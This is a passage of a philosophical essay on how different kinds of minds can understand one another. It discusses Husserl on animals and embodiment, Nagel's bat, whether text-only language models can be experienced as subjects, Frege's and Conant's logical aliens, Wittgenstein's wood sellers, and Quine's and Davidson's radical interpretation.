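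Husserl describes the differences between kinds of subject as strata, layers of mental life that build on one another. In the second book of *Ideas* he says, without much explanation, that animals lack the stratum of theoretical thought. In his 1925 lectures on phenomenological psychology he adds that the higher animals, at least, act as well as passively undergo things, and that they are moved by what they notice, not only by what is there. For example, a deer may run from a harmless noise but stay put in front of a danger it hasn't recognised.

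In the same lectures, Husserl complained that there was no word for "person" wide enough to include such animals. In the wide sense, a person is a being that acts of its own accord and has lasting characteristics. In the narrow sense, a person also knowingly takes part in a society with a history. Animals can be persons only in the wide sense. This distinction removes much of the apparent contradiction between passages where Husserl calls animals persons and those where he denies that they are.

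Their relation to time excludes animals from the narrow sense. Husserl says that animals live in a restricted temporality, and some readers have taken this to mean that they have no real memories and can't picture a future. He considered that view in a manuscript of 1934, but went on to ask whether such a sharp distinction was right. In other notes from the same year he allowed animals some intuitive past and future. He held more consistently that an animal lives among its contemporaries and has no idea of others who died before its birth or will live after its death.

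Young children are in the same position. Husserl recalled that as a child he had the words for birth and death but no notion of either. People acquire these notions through language, when their elders talk about what happened before they were born. Language also separates a meaning from any one occasion of its use, since one person can carve a sentence in stone and another can print the same sentence on paper. Heinämaa says that animals use signals to indicate what they feel or intend, but have no system of signs that turns meanings into shared objects of this kind. An octopus may unscrew the lid of a jar to get the food inside, but it doesn't see the jar as something earlier octopuses left behind. A human and a chimpanzee could therefore share a tree or a quarrel, but not meanings handed down from earlier generations.

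Husserl also believed that each generation of animals repeats the world of the one before. This is too strong, because humpback whales change their songs over the years, and one population can pick up a new song from another. But a whale can take part in a changing tradition without any idea that it is doing so. The example therefore doesn't contradict Husserl's main claim, which is that animals lack this idea.

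### Taking one's own experience apart

Marosan distinguishes three ways Husserl approached animal minds. Husserl started from empathy with the animal's body, varied the essential features of consciousness in imagination, or dismantled his own experience (*Abbau*). The last method treats human consciousness as having three main layers, with conceptual thought and language at the top, perception in the middle and bare sensation at the bottom. To reconstruct a simpler mind, the phenomenologist sets the upper layers aside and asks what kind of life the rest could support.

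A mind without language and concepts could still perceive things, such as a stick or a rival. If it also lacked perception, it would have only a changing flow of sensations. Philosophers now call a subject at this lowest level a minimal mind, and Husserl's candidate was the jellyfish. In Marosan's reconstruction, some of the jellyfish's sensations follow patterns regular enough for it to anticipate what comes next, and it can adjust its expectations when they fail. Instinct drives it towards the sensations that keep it alive. It also feels its own movements, since Husserl held that even the simplest subject must have a lived body. Even a mind this simple would therefore share some features of our experience, including a body, a basic sense of time and the possibility of surprise.

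Marosan accepts that the layers aren't independent. Human perception has developed together with human speech, so perception without language may be quite unlike a dog's. He concludes that the method gives us only limited access to simpler minds. The method seems to me more seriously limited for animals whose senses we lack, because dismantling can only take things away, and we can't get sonar by removing parts of sight and touch.

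### What can be said about a bat

Nagel had already considered this solution. He said he couldn't discover what it is like to be a bat by imagining his present experience with things added, removed, or both.

We can still say a great deal about how a bat perceives. Sound travels at roughly 340 metres per second, so an echo from a moth 1.7 metres away makes the 3.4-metre round trip in about ten milliseconds. Halving the distance halves the delay, and a bat that responds to the delay perceives how far away the moth is. Its sonar information comes in pulses that depend on its own calls, and the moth's colour makes no difference. A deaf physicist could understand all this and use it to predict which moth the bat will turn towards.

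In Nagel's view, only a being that can take up the bat's point of view can grasp what these facts leave out. Different individuals can share a point of view in his sense, since one person can often say correctly what another's experience is like. But he thought that someone can understand such a statement only if they are similar enough to the person it describes to apply it to themselves as well. The less similar two beings are, the less success they can expect in understanding each other's experience.

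Nagel's account resembles Husserl's in that likeness comes in degrees, but they explain different things. Husserl explains how we recognise a subject at all, which is easy with a bat because it struggles and squeals when someone picks it up. Nagel asks what the bat's experience is like, and having a body somewhat like a bat's isn't enough to know that. The likeness can also be in a way of perceiving rather than in general build. In a footnote, Nagel mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping and listening to the result. He says that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's far more refined sonar is like.

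At the end of his paper, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms intelligible to beings who couldn't have them, without relying on empathy or imagination. He suggested beginning by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. He dismissed comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet", but thought structural features might be easier to convey. One could explain, for instance, that orange lies between red and yellow, and that a surface can't look red and green all over at once. He expected the explanation to reach a limit eventually.

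Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities, such as being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite lacks these abilities but is not missing a fact. If they are right, a bat knows no fact about what its sonar is like that we would be unable to understand. We would lack only a skill, which can't be sent in a message. Critics reply that a first taste does seem to teach people something, since they can then believe, truly or falsely, that Vegemite tastes like this to others too.

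Daniel Dennett thought that Nagel underestimated what outside observers can learn. They can rule out many accounts of a bat's experience by finding out what the bat can tell apart and what it ignores, and Dennett saw no reason to assume that anything would remain beyond their reach. Kathleen Akins, who examined the neuroscience of bat sonar, argued that we can't say in advance which aspects of experience the science will leave out. More recently, Andrew Lee has defended objective phenomenology by arguing that a person can understand facts about the structure of an experience without having had it.

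Nagel could answer Dennett that we can rule out wrong accounts without knowing what the right one describes. I think that answer is fair, but by giving it he would concede that we don't know how much can be understood without a similar body. It may be most of what anyone would want to tell another species about perception.

### Minds without bodies

A language model that exchanges only text seems to have less in common with us bodily than a jellyfish does. A follower of Husserl might therefore argue as follows:

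1. To experience another being as a subject, one must perceive a body like one's own.
2. A text-only system presents no such body to its users.
3. So its users can't experience it as a subject.
4. So they can't understand it as one.

Letters pose a problem for the first premise, because a reader can share a stranger's grief without seeing the stranger. Kekki (2024), in *The perceived object in media-based empathy*, observes that phenomenologists have found such cases difficult because their accounts centre on perceiving a living body, and here people perceive something else, such as a screen. She applies the idea of *Wortleib*, roughly the living body of a word, from Edith Stein, a student of Husserl's who wrote her doctoral thesis on empathy. If written words can play this part, a text may provide what the first premise demands without resembling a human body.

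Husserl's defenders can reply that the reader recognises a mind behind the letter because she has met people before. She knows that letters have writers, and she imagines the writer's body. Readers of a language model's text can easily do the same, but there may be no one behind the text. The model would then be a kind of wax figure, but one that closer inspection wouldn't expose. Husserl's figure was exposed because it didn't move, but a model keeps answering as people do, because it learned from what people wrote. It may mistakenly mention a weekend with its children, but its makers can train it not to. Consistent behaviour is good evidence of a subject only if something without a subject would probably behave differently. We no longer have much reason to think this is true of fluent text.

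Working together might be a better substitute for the body than talking. Heinämaa mentions responsiveness, spontaneity and reflexive movement as marks of a living body. When a person and a program repair a set of accounts together, each correcting the other's work, the program responds to the person's changes, and with a long enough task it may start on things nobody asked for. But nothing it does to the accounts corresponds to a reflexive movement such as a man scratching his own nose. Since the sense of a lived body begins with touching oneself, joint work doesn't supply what pairing is supposed to transfer, though it may be enough for repairing the accounts.

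The second premise stops being true once someone gives the system a face or hands. Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I*, asks what people empathize with when they empathize with a social robot, if it has no emotions or beliefs, and compares robots with fictional characters. People grieve for Anna Karenina while knowing that she never lived, and they may be able to feel for a robot in the same way, without being mistaken about what it is. If so, the perceived likeness that the first premise requires isn't enough to show that the robot is a subject of experience.

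Thomas Fuchs instead argues that true understanding and empathy require the subjectivity inherent to living beings, according to *New paper explores the blurred lines between AI and human communication* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024). His requirement is being alive, which doesn't depend on resembling us. A jellyfish is alive though it hardly resembles us, and a good android would not be alive even if it resembled us closely. Pairing can't show that Fuchs is right, because it explains how subjects appear to each other and not what makes something a subject.

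Husserl might still have a reason to rule out bodiless minds altogether. According to Kern, Leibniz had already held that every finite mind must have a body because it is a point of view on the world, and that the purely spiritual angels of medieval philosophy are therefore impossible. Kern credits Husserl with grounding this thesis in experience. On Husserl's account, subjects could not experience one another at all without experiencing their own body here and another body over there.

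This argument shows at most that bodiless minds could never meet as subjects, not that there are none. Husserl said that plants might be sensitive even though we have no way to tell, and bodiless minds might likewise exist even if they could never meet. A better argument starts from Husserl's claim about perspective and adds that the lived body is the place from which things appear. Even if we accept this despite the conscious fog, it applies only to minds that perceive things in space. A mind that only did arithmetic would need no left or right. It is unclear whether such a mind could be conscious, but the argument from perspective doesn't rule it out.

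An artificial system may also have a body, since it runs on machines that take up space and get hot. It seems to lack any feeling of those machines from within, but we can't use that to prove that it isn't a subject, because only a subject could have such a feeling.

Recent Husserlian writing on artificial consciousness doesn't close the gap. *Husserl's concept of transcendental consciousness and the problem of AI consciousness* (2024) concludes that an artificial system probably can't have the kind of consciousness Husserl described. It argues that such a system, as a human creation, can operate only in the field of phenomena, whereas human intelligence can also operate at the level of being itself. But a thing's origin doesn't by itself settle what it can do, so the conclusion requires a further reason why everything humans build has this limit. *Analysing AI via Husserl and Kuhn* is less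 definite. It proposes that describing consciousness in Husserl's terms would bring about a paradigm shift in artificial intelligence research and help us understand the potential for consciousness in machines.

I think the best case in favour from Husserl would rest on his claim that the essential structures of consciousness hold for any conscious being, whatever its species. His description of embodied subjects doesn't require flesh. If engineers built a system with a position, a body that it felt and moved, and a single stream of experience, it would fit the description. But as with Nagel's robots, a system's position and movement would not show whether it felt or experienced anything.

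The fourth step of the argument also depends on what "understand" means. Kern reports that in 1918 Husserl distinguished two directions that empathy can take. In direct empathy, which always comes first, we attend to what the other experiences. In oblique empathy, we attend to the other's experiencing itself. A climber who follows her guide's eyes to a loose rock is thinking about the rock. Much of what people ask of language models also concerns things in the world. An engineer who asks where a bridge is likely to crack can check the answer against the bridge without settling whether the system experiences anything.

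A body helps in understanding another mind's reasons, but it may not be necessary. Someone who has never gone without food for more than a day can understand why a starving man steals bread, because she knows what food does for people and has felt some hunger herself. A system that had never been hungry could learn from books what food does for people and expect the theft. But to see the theft as reasonable for the man, and not just as something starving people tend to do, it would also have to grasp how the act follows from what he wants and believes.

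## Whether all thinkers must share a logic

To see how an act follows from wants and beliefs, we need some idea of which conclusions follow from which premises. Two minds that disagreed completely about this could not understand each other's reasons, and perhaps could not translate each other's statements either. Philosophers usually study this question by imagining a "logical alien", a thinker whose laws of thought contradict ours.

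### An unknown kind of madness

Frege introduced such beings in 1893, in the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (English edition 2013). He wanted to prove the laws of arithmetic from a few basic laws of logic, so he had to say what a law of logic is. He spends much of the foreword attacking psychologism, which Husserl later attacked too.

Frege's example is the law of identity, which says that every object is identical with itself. If psychologism is right, the law means that people are unable to take an object to be different from itself. Frege asked sarcastically whether it then applied to people in 1893. As Conant (1991) explains in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, Frege thought that this rewriting replaced the law with a different claim. The original law mentions neither people nor dates, and it could be true even if everybody rejected it.

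Frege imagined that we met beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. He thought a psychologistic logician could only report that each group has its own laws, whereas he would say that we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

Frege called such beings mad, which is not an argument, but he also gave an argument against psychologism. If we met them, we would naturally ask whether they or we were right. A psychologistic logician can't allow that question, because any answer would appeal to laws of truth that don't describe anybody's psychology. But if he drops it, he has trouble recommending his own theory, because on that theory, calling something true only reports that minds like ours can't help believing it. The other beings may be unable to believe the theory at all.

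Descartes had held a religious version of the view Frege attacked. He thought that God could have made contradictory statements true together, but gave humans minds that can't conceive of it. He said we can know that God had this power without grasping how, just as we can touch a mountain but can't put our arms around it. Natural selection, rather than God, may have given us brains that reject contradictions, and could have produced different brains elsewhere. But this would explain only why we believe the law of non-contradiction, and a being whose ancestors survived without believing it could still be wrong.

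### Truth for one species

Section 36 of the *Prolegomena*, the first volume of Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900), contains a parallel argument. Husserl was arguing against the view that truth is relative to a species, so that whatever the members of a species must believe, because of how they are made, is true for that species. Suppose humans must believe that a certain comet will hit the moon, and Martians must believe that it will miss. On this view, the same claim is true for humans and false for Martians. Husserl replied that nothing can be both true and false, given what those words mean. He thought that adding "for humans" doesn't help, because "true for humans" can only sensibly mean "among the truths that humans are able to know".

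A relativist will say that this assumes a disputed meaning of "true". Husserl had better arguments. He asked about a species whose constitution forced its members to believe that there was no such constitution. Relativism implies that it would be true for them that the constitution didn't exist. Yet it must exist, and not only for us, since it supposedly makes things true for them. He also objected that the constitution of a species is a fact with a date and causes, whereas nothing causes twice two to be four, even though a child's judgement that it is four has causes, such as teaching.

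Husserl also considered beings who reject the principle of contradiction, the law that a statement and its denial are not both true. If they use "true" and "false" as we do, they are mistaken, because the principle belongs to the meaning of those words. If they use the words differently, the dispute is only verbal. For instance, they might call propositions "trees" and reject one of our sentences without rejecting anything we meant by it.

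If Husserl is right, a message from another species can't be true for its sender and false for us. Suppose we translate a radio signal as a warning that a nearby star is about to explode. It would then make sense to look at the star, and to tell the sender if the warning is mistaken.

The argument doesn't show that we could always check what another species knows. A species might know a theorem whose shortest proof would take a human a million years to read. The theorem would be just as true for us, but we would have to take their word for it. Two species might know almost none of the same truths, and so have very little to discuss. The *Prolegomena* therefore doesn't support the second premise of Husserl's later argument in *Ideas I*, that all subjects can in principle know the same things. In the earlier book he held only that for every truth there could have been some being with insight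 into it.

### Disagreeing with a logical alien

Frege seems to have shown that there are no logical aliens, much as a zoologist might show that there are no unicorns. Conant argues that Frege's reasoning leads to a stranger conclusion. It starts from what it takes for two beings to disagree:

1. Two judgements conflict only if they can't both be true. So anyone who says that an alien's judgements conflict with ours is already using logic to compare them.
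2. If we leave logic out, we can say only that the alien makes different noises from us. Two cows that moo differently don't disagree.
3. So either the alien shares some logic with us, or we have no reason to think that it makes judgements.

Conant thinks this only seems to prove that a thoroughly illogical thinker is impossible, because "illogical thought" has no meaning. To call something impossible, we have to know what we are ruling out. We can deny that there are unicorns in the garden because we know what a unicorn would be like. But if someone says that there are no glims in the garden, and nobody has given "glim" a meaning, he hasn't told us anything about the garden. On Frege's own account, someone who makes a judgement grasps a thought and then accepts or rejects it. If nothing illogical counts as a thought, we have no idea of an illogical thinker to grasp or reject, so "There cannot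 be illogical thought" is as empty as the claim it seems to deny.

Conant finds this conclusion in Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus* and rejects a popular way of softening it. P. M. S. Hacker and Peter Geach read Wittgenstein as holding that such sentences are strictly nonsense but still convey a truth that nobody can put into words. Conant replies that if Hacker and Geach can tell us what this truth is, somebody has put it into words, and if they can't, they haven't conveyed anything.

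One could object that the argument concerns only what we could recognise as thinking, and that a being might think without our being able to tell. Conant could answer that the objector still has to explain what "thinking" means when nothing a being does agrees or conflicts with anything else. That is a fair demand, though it doesn't prove that nobody could meet it. Philosophers are still arguing about the essay. A 2020 collection that reprints it with eight commentaries runs to 1,069 pages, according to La Vie des idées (2021). Whether logical aliens are impossible or the phrase is empty makes little difference to an astronomer, who has nothing to look for in either case.

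### Thinking badly and not thinking

Conant's problem arises only if logic is constitutive of thinking, meaning that nothing counts as thinking unless it follows the laws of logic. On the rival, normative view, the laws are standards for thinking, and someone who breaks them is still thinking, but wrongly. Traffic rules are normative, because a driver who runs a red light is still driving. The rules of chess are closer to being constitutive, because people who move the pieces at random aren't playing chess.

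Frege's text supports both readings. He wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one "ought to think if one is to think at all". The word "ought" suggests that one could think otherwise, while "at all" suggests that one couldn't. He also said that we can suppose there are beings who reject the law of identity, but we can't suppose that they are right, because we can't reject the law ourselves. Dirk Greimann takes these beings to be thinkers, though very bad ones. Readers of Kant have a similar dispute. Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, reports Clinton Tolley's view that Kant's laws of logic separate thought from what isn't thought, rather than correct thinking from incorrect.

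The strongest form of the constitutive view is hard to believe. Suppose a man knows that his street is always wet after rain. He sees that it is wet and concludes that it must have rained, forgetting that the council washes the street on Fridays. He has made a logical mistake, but he was surely thinking. Husserl would have agreed. When it was suggested that there could be beings whose judgements don't in fact obey the principles of logic, he replied that we are such beings.

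The normative view has trouble at the other extreme. If some beings never saw a conflict between saying that a pot is full and saying that it isn't, we would have no clear reason to think they were wrong about the pot, or even talking about it.

A 2024 proposal takes a middle course by making the requirement relative to the agent. A thinker need not always obey the basic laws of logic, but she must be sensitive to them and accept their authority. A chess player who absent-mindedly moves her knight like a bishop is still playing chess if she takes the move back when someone points it out, but not if she sees nothing wrong with it. Likewise, the man in the wet street is thinking, because he would withdraw his conclusion if a neighbour mentioned the council. A logical alien wouldn't withdraw hers. On this proposal, she might still understand sentences, but she couldn't judge them to be true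 or false, because judging aims at truth and she rejects the laws that preserve it.

As a reading of Frege, the proposal relies on a passage about someone who discards the law of identity, falls into confusion and finally gives up all judgement. Frege added that he would neither dispute nor endorse "this opinion", and it isn't clear how much of the passage he meant.

This account of thinking suits beings that can argue with us better than it suits animals. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that reaches a meeting of three paths, sniffs at two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog behaves as if it had reasoned by elimination, but nobody can explain a fallacy to it. It doesn't judge if judging requires accepting the authority of a law, but perhaps it does if turning back when the trail goes cold is enough. Either way, a hunter can coordinate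 with the dog.

### The wood sellers

In his later work *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines people who price a pile of wood by the area it covers, whatever its height. This case is easier to assess than Frege's because Wittgenstein describes what the people do. Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* discusses Barry Stroud's view that Wittgenstein was trying to avoid both Frege's position, on which the sellers must be insane, and a kind of conventionalism, on which there could simply be ways of inferring, counting and calculating different from ours.

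Suppose the sellers charge ten coins for each square metre of ground the wood covers, so a stack two metres by three, and one metre high, costs 60 coins. A visitor tries to show them their mistake by spreading the same logs out to half the height, so that they cover twelve square metres. Wittgenstein thought the sellers might agree that there was now a lot of wood and that it cost more, in this case 120 coins. He said we would then presumably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood".

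So far, the sellers are only measuring something different, the area a pile covers. They multiply as we do and apply one rule to every pile. We price some things this way too, as when a farmer sells a field and usually charges by its area, not by the depth of its soil. If the sellers know that a taller pile will burn for longer and don't care, they have odd priorities but ordinary logic. The visitor can trade with them, and can translate "a lot of wood" as "wood that covers a lot of ground". Even though he shares their logic, he may not understand why anyone would want to pay for area.

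The sellers would seem to reason differently from us if they agreed that a pile covering more ground always costs more, and that the first pile covers more ground than the second, but denied that the first pile costs more. If they withdrew the denial after the visitor went over it with them, they would have made an ordinary mistake. If they never withdrew it, and treated every pile this way, the visitor would no longer have reason to think they had a rule about area, since he worked out the rule from what they said and charged. Conant's dilemma applies here too, because the more completely their logic seems to differ from ours, the less reason we have to think we understood them.

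The wood sellers would not be trading if the payments made no difference to what anyone did. If they handed over the wood no matter what they were paid, nobody ever refused a price, and all the coins went back to their owners in the evening, the visitor would probably be watching a ceremony. There is no exact point at which trade becomes ceremony, but the difference lies in what the people do with the wood and the coins, and their logic need not change from one to the other.

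### People who defend a different logic

Some humans reject logical laws that most logicians accept, and we still understand them well. Classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, includes the law of excluded middle, under which either a statement or its denial is true. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, denied that this law always holds for infinite collections.

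The difference shows in the question of whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. A classical mathematician can argue that √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 again gives √2 to the power 2, which is 2. So there is an example either way. An intuitionist objects that this doesn't tell us which example is the right one. She accepts the conclusion on other grounds, because √2 to the power log₂ 9 is 3, and both √2 and log₂ 9 are irrational. The two mathematicians can identify the step they disagree about and explain why. In 1933, Kurt Gödel showed how to rewrite every theorem of classical arithmetic as one that an intuitionist accepts.

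Dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, departs further from classical logic. Its best-known defender, Graham Priest, holds that "This sentence is not true" is both true and not true. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If it is raining and not raining, then it is raining, and so either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is also not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Priest denies that the last step is always valid, so he can accept a few contradictions without accepting every statement.

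Husserl would have said that Priest is either mistaken or using "true" in another sense. But even if that is right, Priest's opponents understand him and argue with him, which they couldn't do with Frege's aliens. Priest is also a problem for the agent-relative proposal, which counts the principle of contradiction among the basic laws, because he is plainly thinking when he argues that the principle has exceptions.

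Understanding another being therefore seems to require less than a complete shared logic. Some of what it says must exclude other things it could have said, because if it accepted every sentence, we would learn nothing from its accepting any one of them. To follow its reasons, we must also recognise some of the consequences it draws. Even complete agreement about logic would leave much unshared, since logic in Kant's general sense ignores all differences between objects. Bruno describes a thinker who obeys every law of that logic but claims to know things as they are apart from any possible experience. Bruno finds her intelligible though mistaken, and thinks people often reason as she does. The conscious fog could agree with us about every law of logic while perceiving tables in a way we can't imagine.

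It is also hard to know which laws of logic nobody could ever have reason to give up. Conant recalls an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It once seemed inconceivable that someone could travel in a straight line and arrive back where he started, but general relativity allows universes where this happens. This changed geometry, not logic, so physicists could explain it to doubters using reasoning that both sides accepted. An apparent contradiction in an alien message would most likely be a mistake in our translation, but we couldn't rule out that the sender had a good argument for the contradiction.

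## Interpreting a speaker with no common language

We can blame a translation for an apparent contradiction only if we can test translations. Scholars of dead languages often have a related language or a bilingual inscription to start from, but an interpreter of a non-human speaker might have neither. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter could do with only the speaker's behavior and nearby events as evidence.

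### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) called this task radical translation. He imagined a linguist living among people whose language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess and sets out to test it.

Quine's linguist has to ask questions as well as listen. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will normally volunteer only one of them, so the linguist can't tell from listening that she would have accepted all three. He has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether she agrees. But he doesn't yet know how these people express agreement, and he can't rely on gestures, since Turkish gestures for "yes" and "no" are nearly the reverse of English ones. He notices that people answer his questions with either "Evet" or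 "Yok", so he tries repeating their own remarks back to them. If they mostly answer "Evet", it probably means "yes", because people tend to agree with what they have just said. He also tries answering their remarks with each word, to see which one they take more calmly.

The linguist can now check whether the situations that prompt agreement with "Gavagai?" are the ones in which he would agree with "Rabbit?". He also has to check that the rabbit is what prompts the agreement, because people might agree with a sentence that meant somebody was away tracking a giraffe whether or not a rabbit was there. So he asks once before the rabbit appears and once after, and sees whether the answer changes. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to accept it, together with those that would prompt her to reject it. By a stimulation he meant what reaches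 the senses, such as a changing pattern of light on the eyes, because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

Even when a translation is correct, speakers of the two languages may not agree to the sentence in exactly the same situations. Quine imagined a local fly that stays near rabbits. The local speakers know this, so they agree to "Gavagai?" when they see the fly beside a half-hidden animal, while the linguist sees only something moving in the grass. Quine found no principled way to separate what "gavagai" means from what everyone there knows about rabbits.

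A translator can use the same questions to identify some logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns agreement into disagreement and disagreement into agreement. It means "and" if people accept the combined sentence exactly when they accept both its parts. A translator who reports that some people accept "p and not p" has therefore probably mistranslated "and" or "not", because words that passed these tests would not behave that way. Quine was also suspicious of translations that attribute other absurd beliefs to people. A community might really believe that all rabbits are reincarnated men, but he thought a translator should conclude this only if avoiding it would make the rest of the translation much more complicated.

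### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

These tests show at most that the sentence "Gavagai" matches the sentence "Rabbit", not that the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits. Quine pointed out that the word might apply to undetached parts of rabbits or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. It might even name the single scattered object that all the world's rabbits make up. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are rabbit parts, a rabbit stage and a portion of the scattered object, and pointing at one means pointing at them all.

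To find out whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits, the linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A rabbit that has hopped across a clearing is the same rabbit at a different stage. But the linguist would also have to translate the local expression for "is the same as". Suppose people use a certain expression to relate the rabbit before its hop to the rabbit after it. If the expression means "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits, but if it means "is a stage of the same animal as", they are rabbit stages. Quine called such guesses about words analytical hypotheses. He thought that by adjusting enough of them in combination, two linguists could write different translation manuals that both fitted everything the speakers said or would ever say.

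Quine thought that there is a fact about whether the sentence "Gavagai" matches "Rabbit", but none about whether the word applies to rabbits or to rabbit stages. This is part of his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, which also covers whole sentences. He claimed that for countless sentences that observation can't check directly, two equally good translation manuals could give translations that no one would count as equivalent. This claim is hard to assess without an example, and Quine never produced such a pair of manuals because, he said, it would mean doing the whole work of translation twice.

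A real linguist would immediately take the word to mean "rabbit", since conspicuous whole things tend to have short names. Quine accepted this as a working rule but warned against mistaking it for a law about how people speak. It may be close to a law for humans, because psychologists have found that young children usually take a new word to name a whole object rather than one of its parts. That finding is good evidence about human speakers, but not about a creature that evolved elsewhere.

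This uncertainty about words hardly hinders coordination. A hunter who thinks that "gavagai" means a rabbit stage will look at the same patch of grass as everyone else. Two beings could warn each other, trade and hunt together for years without dividing the world into the same objects.

Quine's method depends on similar senses because it matches what reaches the linguist's eyes with what reaches the speaker's. A human and a being with no eyes could never make that match. Quine later stopped requiring it and looked instead at whether conversation went smoothly. Davidson preferred to match events in the world, such as a rabbit running past, which beings with different senses might both notice.

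### The principle of charity

Davidson called his version of the task radical interpretation. He wanted a theory that would state when each sentence of a language is true. For German, it would state that "Es regnet" is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time. A translation manual only pairs sentences with sentences, so someone could use one to turn Turkish into Finnish without understanding either. Since speakers can form endless new sentences, Davidson's theory has to derive these truth conditions from a limited stock of words and rules for combining them. He adapted methods for this from the logician Alfred Tarski.

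The interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. He can often learn this before he knows what the sentences mean. He first looks for patterns that reveal the logical words. He then turns to sentences that people accept at some times and reject at others, such as "It is raining". He leaves sentences about distant or invisible things until later.

A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) gives the example of an interpreter trying to understand a speaker called Karla. If he knew what her sentence meant, he could infer her belief from her accepting it, and if he knew her belief, he could work out what the sentence meant. He knows neither, so his problem is like having to find two numbers when told only that they add up to ten.

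Davidson's principle of charity provides the missing information. The interpreter assumes that Karla's beliefs are mostly true by his own standards. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe this in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* as holding belief constant and solving for meaning. If Karla accepts a sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, the interpreter concludes that she believes it is raining when she accepts the sentence, and that the sentence means it is raining.

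Davidson later divided charity into two principles. The principle of correspondence is that the interpreter should find the speaker mostly right about her surroundings, and the principle of coherence is that he should find her largely rational. Ludwig notes that the two can conflict. Suppose Karla puts up an umbrella under a clear sky because water is dripping from a sprinkler on a balcony above her. If the interpreter supposes that she mistakenly thinks it is raining, he finds her more rational but less often right.

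Davidson came to think "charity" a poor name for the principle, because it suggests a kindness to the speaker. He considered charity a condition of understanding anyone at all. "Charity is forced on us; whether we like it or not", he wrote, in a passage that Mantykoski quotes in *Untranslatable Languages* (2006). He reasoned that an interpreter can't identify a mistake until he has matched many of the speaker's sentences with sentences of his own. Before that, an odd remark may show only that the interpreter has misunderstood it.

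Davidson also thought that a belief is about a particular thing only because the believer has many other beliefs about that thing. He questioned whether some ancient people believed the earth was flat, since if they didn't think of it as one of several large bodies circling a hot star, they may not have been thinking about the earth. The example seems to go too far, since they stood on the earth and ploughed it. But if they had also denied that it was under their feet and that anything grew on it, we would have good reason to doubt that the word we translate as "earth" meant that.

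Davidson also claimed that speakers are in fact mostly right. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, says Davidson argued that what is in our minds entails something about how things are outside them. Interpreters must assume that speakers are mostly right, but that doesn't make it true. A detective may have to assume that one of two witnesses is honest to make progress on a case, though both may be lying. To show that speakers really are mostly right, Davidson needed an account of how thoughts come to be about things.

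### A signal when stones fall

Suppose that explorers on another planet watch a creature that lives below a cliff and usually flashes blue when stones fall. In a month, it flashes at 37 of 40 falls and twice when nothing falls. The explorers first guess that the flash means "A stone is falling", but other combinations of meaning and belief would produce the same 39 flashes.

| What the flash might mean | What the creature would have to believe when it flashes |
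|---|---|
| "A stone is falling" | That a stone is falling, which is nearly always true |
| "A bird is landing" | That a bird is landing, because it takes falling stones for birds |
| "Nothing is moving" | That nothing is moving, which is nearly always false |

Charity favours the first row, and further observation doesn't remove the need for charity. Suppose birds do live on the planet and the creature gives a green flash whenever one lands. Someone who prefers the second row can still say that the creature mistakes birds for something else, and that the green flash is its word for that other thing.

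If the creature could be mistaken about nearly everything, the explorers could defend any translation by attributing whatever false beliefs would explain the flashes, and no observation would count against it. They would have no reason to prefer "A stone is falling" to "My grandmother is singing". They can still allow for occasional mistakes. If a shadow moved across the cliff both times the creature flashed without a fall, they can understand why it was mistaken. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should look for intelligible beliefs, including intelligible errors, and not simply for as much agreement as possible. That advice is especially useful with a creature whose situation is very different from ours.

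Suppose the creature can feel ground tremors too faint for humans to notice, and flashes when it feels one. Tremors start most of the stonefalls, but the two extra flashes came with tremors that dislodged nothing, and the three falls without a flash were stones released by melting ice. The creature appears to make five errors if the explorers translate its flashes as "A stone is falling", and none if they translate them as "The ground is trembling". The principle of charity therefore leads explorers to the correct translation only if they know about the tremors.

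The explorers could find this out with a seismometer. Even without one, they could push some stones off the ledge by hand and see that the creature doesn't flash. Mantykoski makes a related point about a community of colour-blind people who have one word, "gred", for everything red or green. They can't see the difference between the two colours, but they can notice that other people are much better at finding strawberries in a field. We can often detect a sense we lack by observing what those who have it can do. But if the creature reacted to something that had no effect on anything the explorers could observe or measure, its flashes would seem random to them.

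The flash might also be an order to get out of the way, or an involuntary reaction like a cough, rather than a statement. Quine's linguist could ask "Gavagai?" and get an answer, and the explorers need something similar. They could produce a blue flash when no stone was falling and the ground was still, and see whether the creature looked up at the cliff, ignored them, or responded with a regular signal of its own.

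### Triangulation

In this test, the explorers and the creature react to each other as well as to the cliff. Davidson came to think that thoughts get their objects from this kind of arrangement, which he called triangulation. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes his description of it, in which two or more creatures respond at once to the same distant things and to each other's responses. Davidson compared it to teaching a word by pointing, except that the exchange creates the meaning.

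The argument, simplified from Ludwig's version, is this:

1. In the simplest cases, a thought is about whatever usually causes thoughts of that kind.
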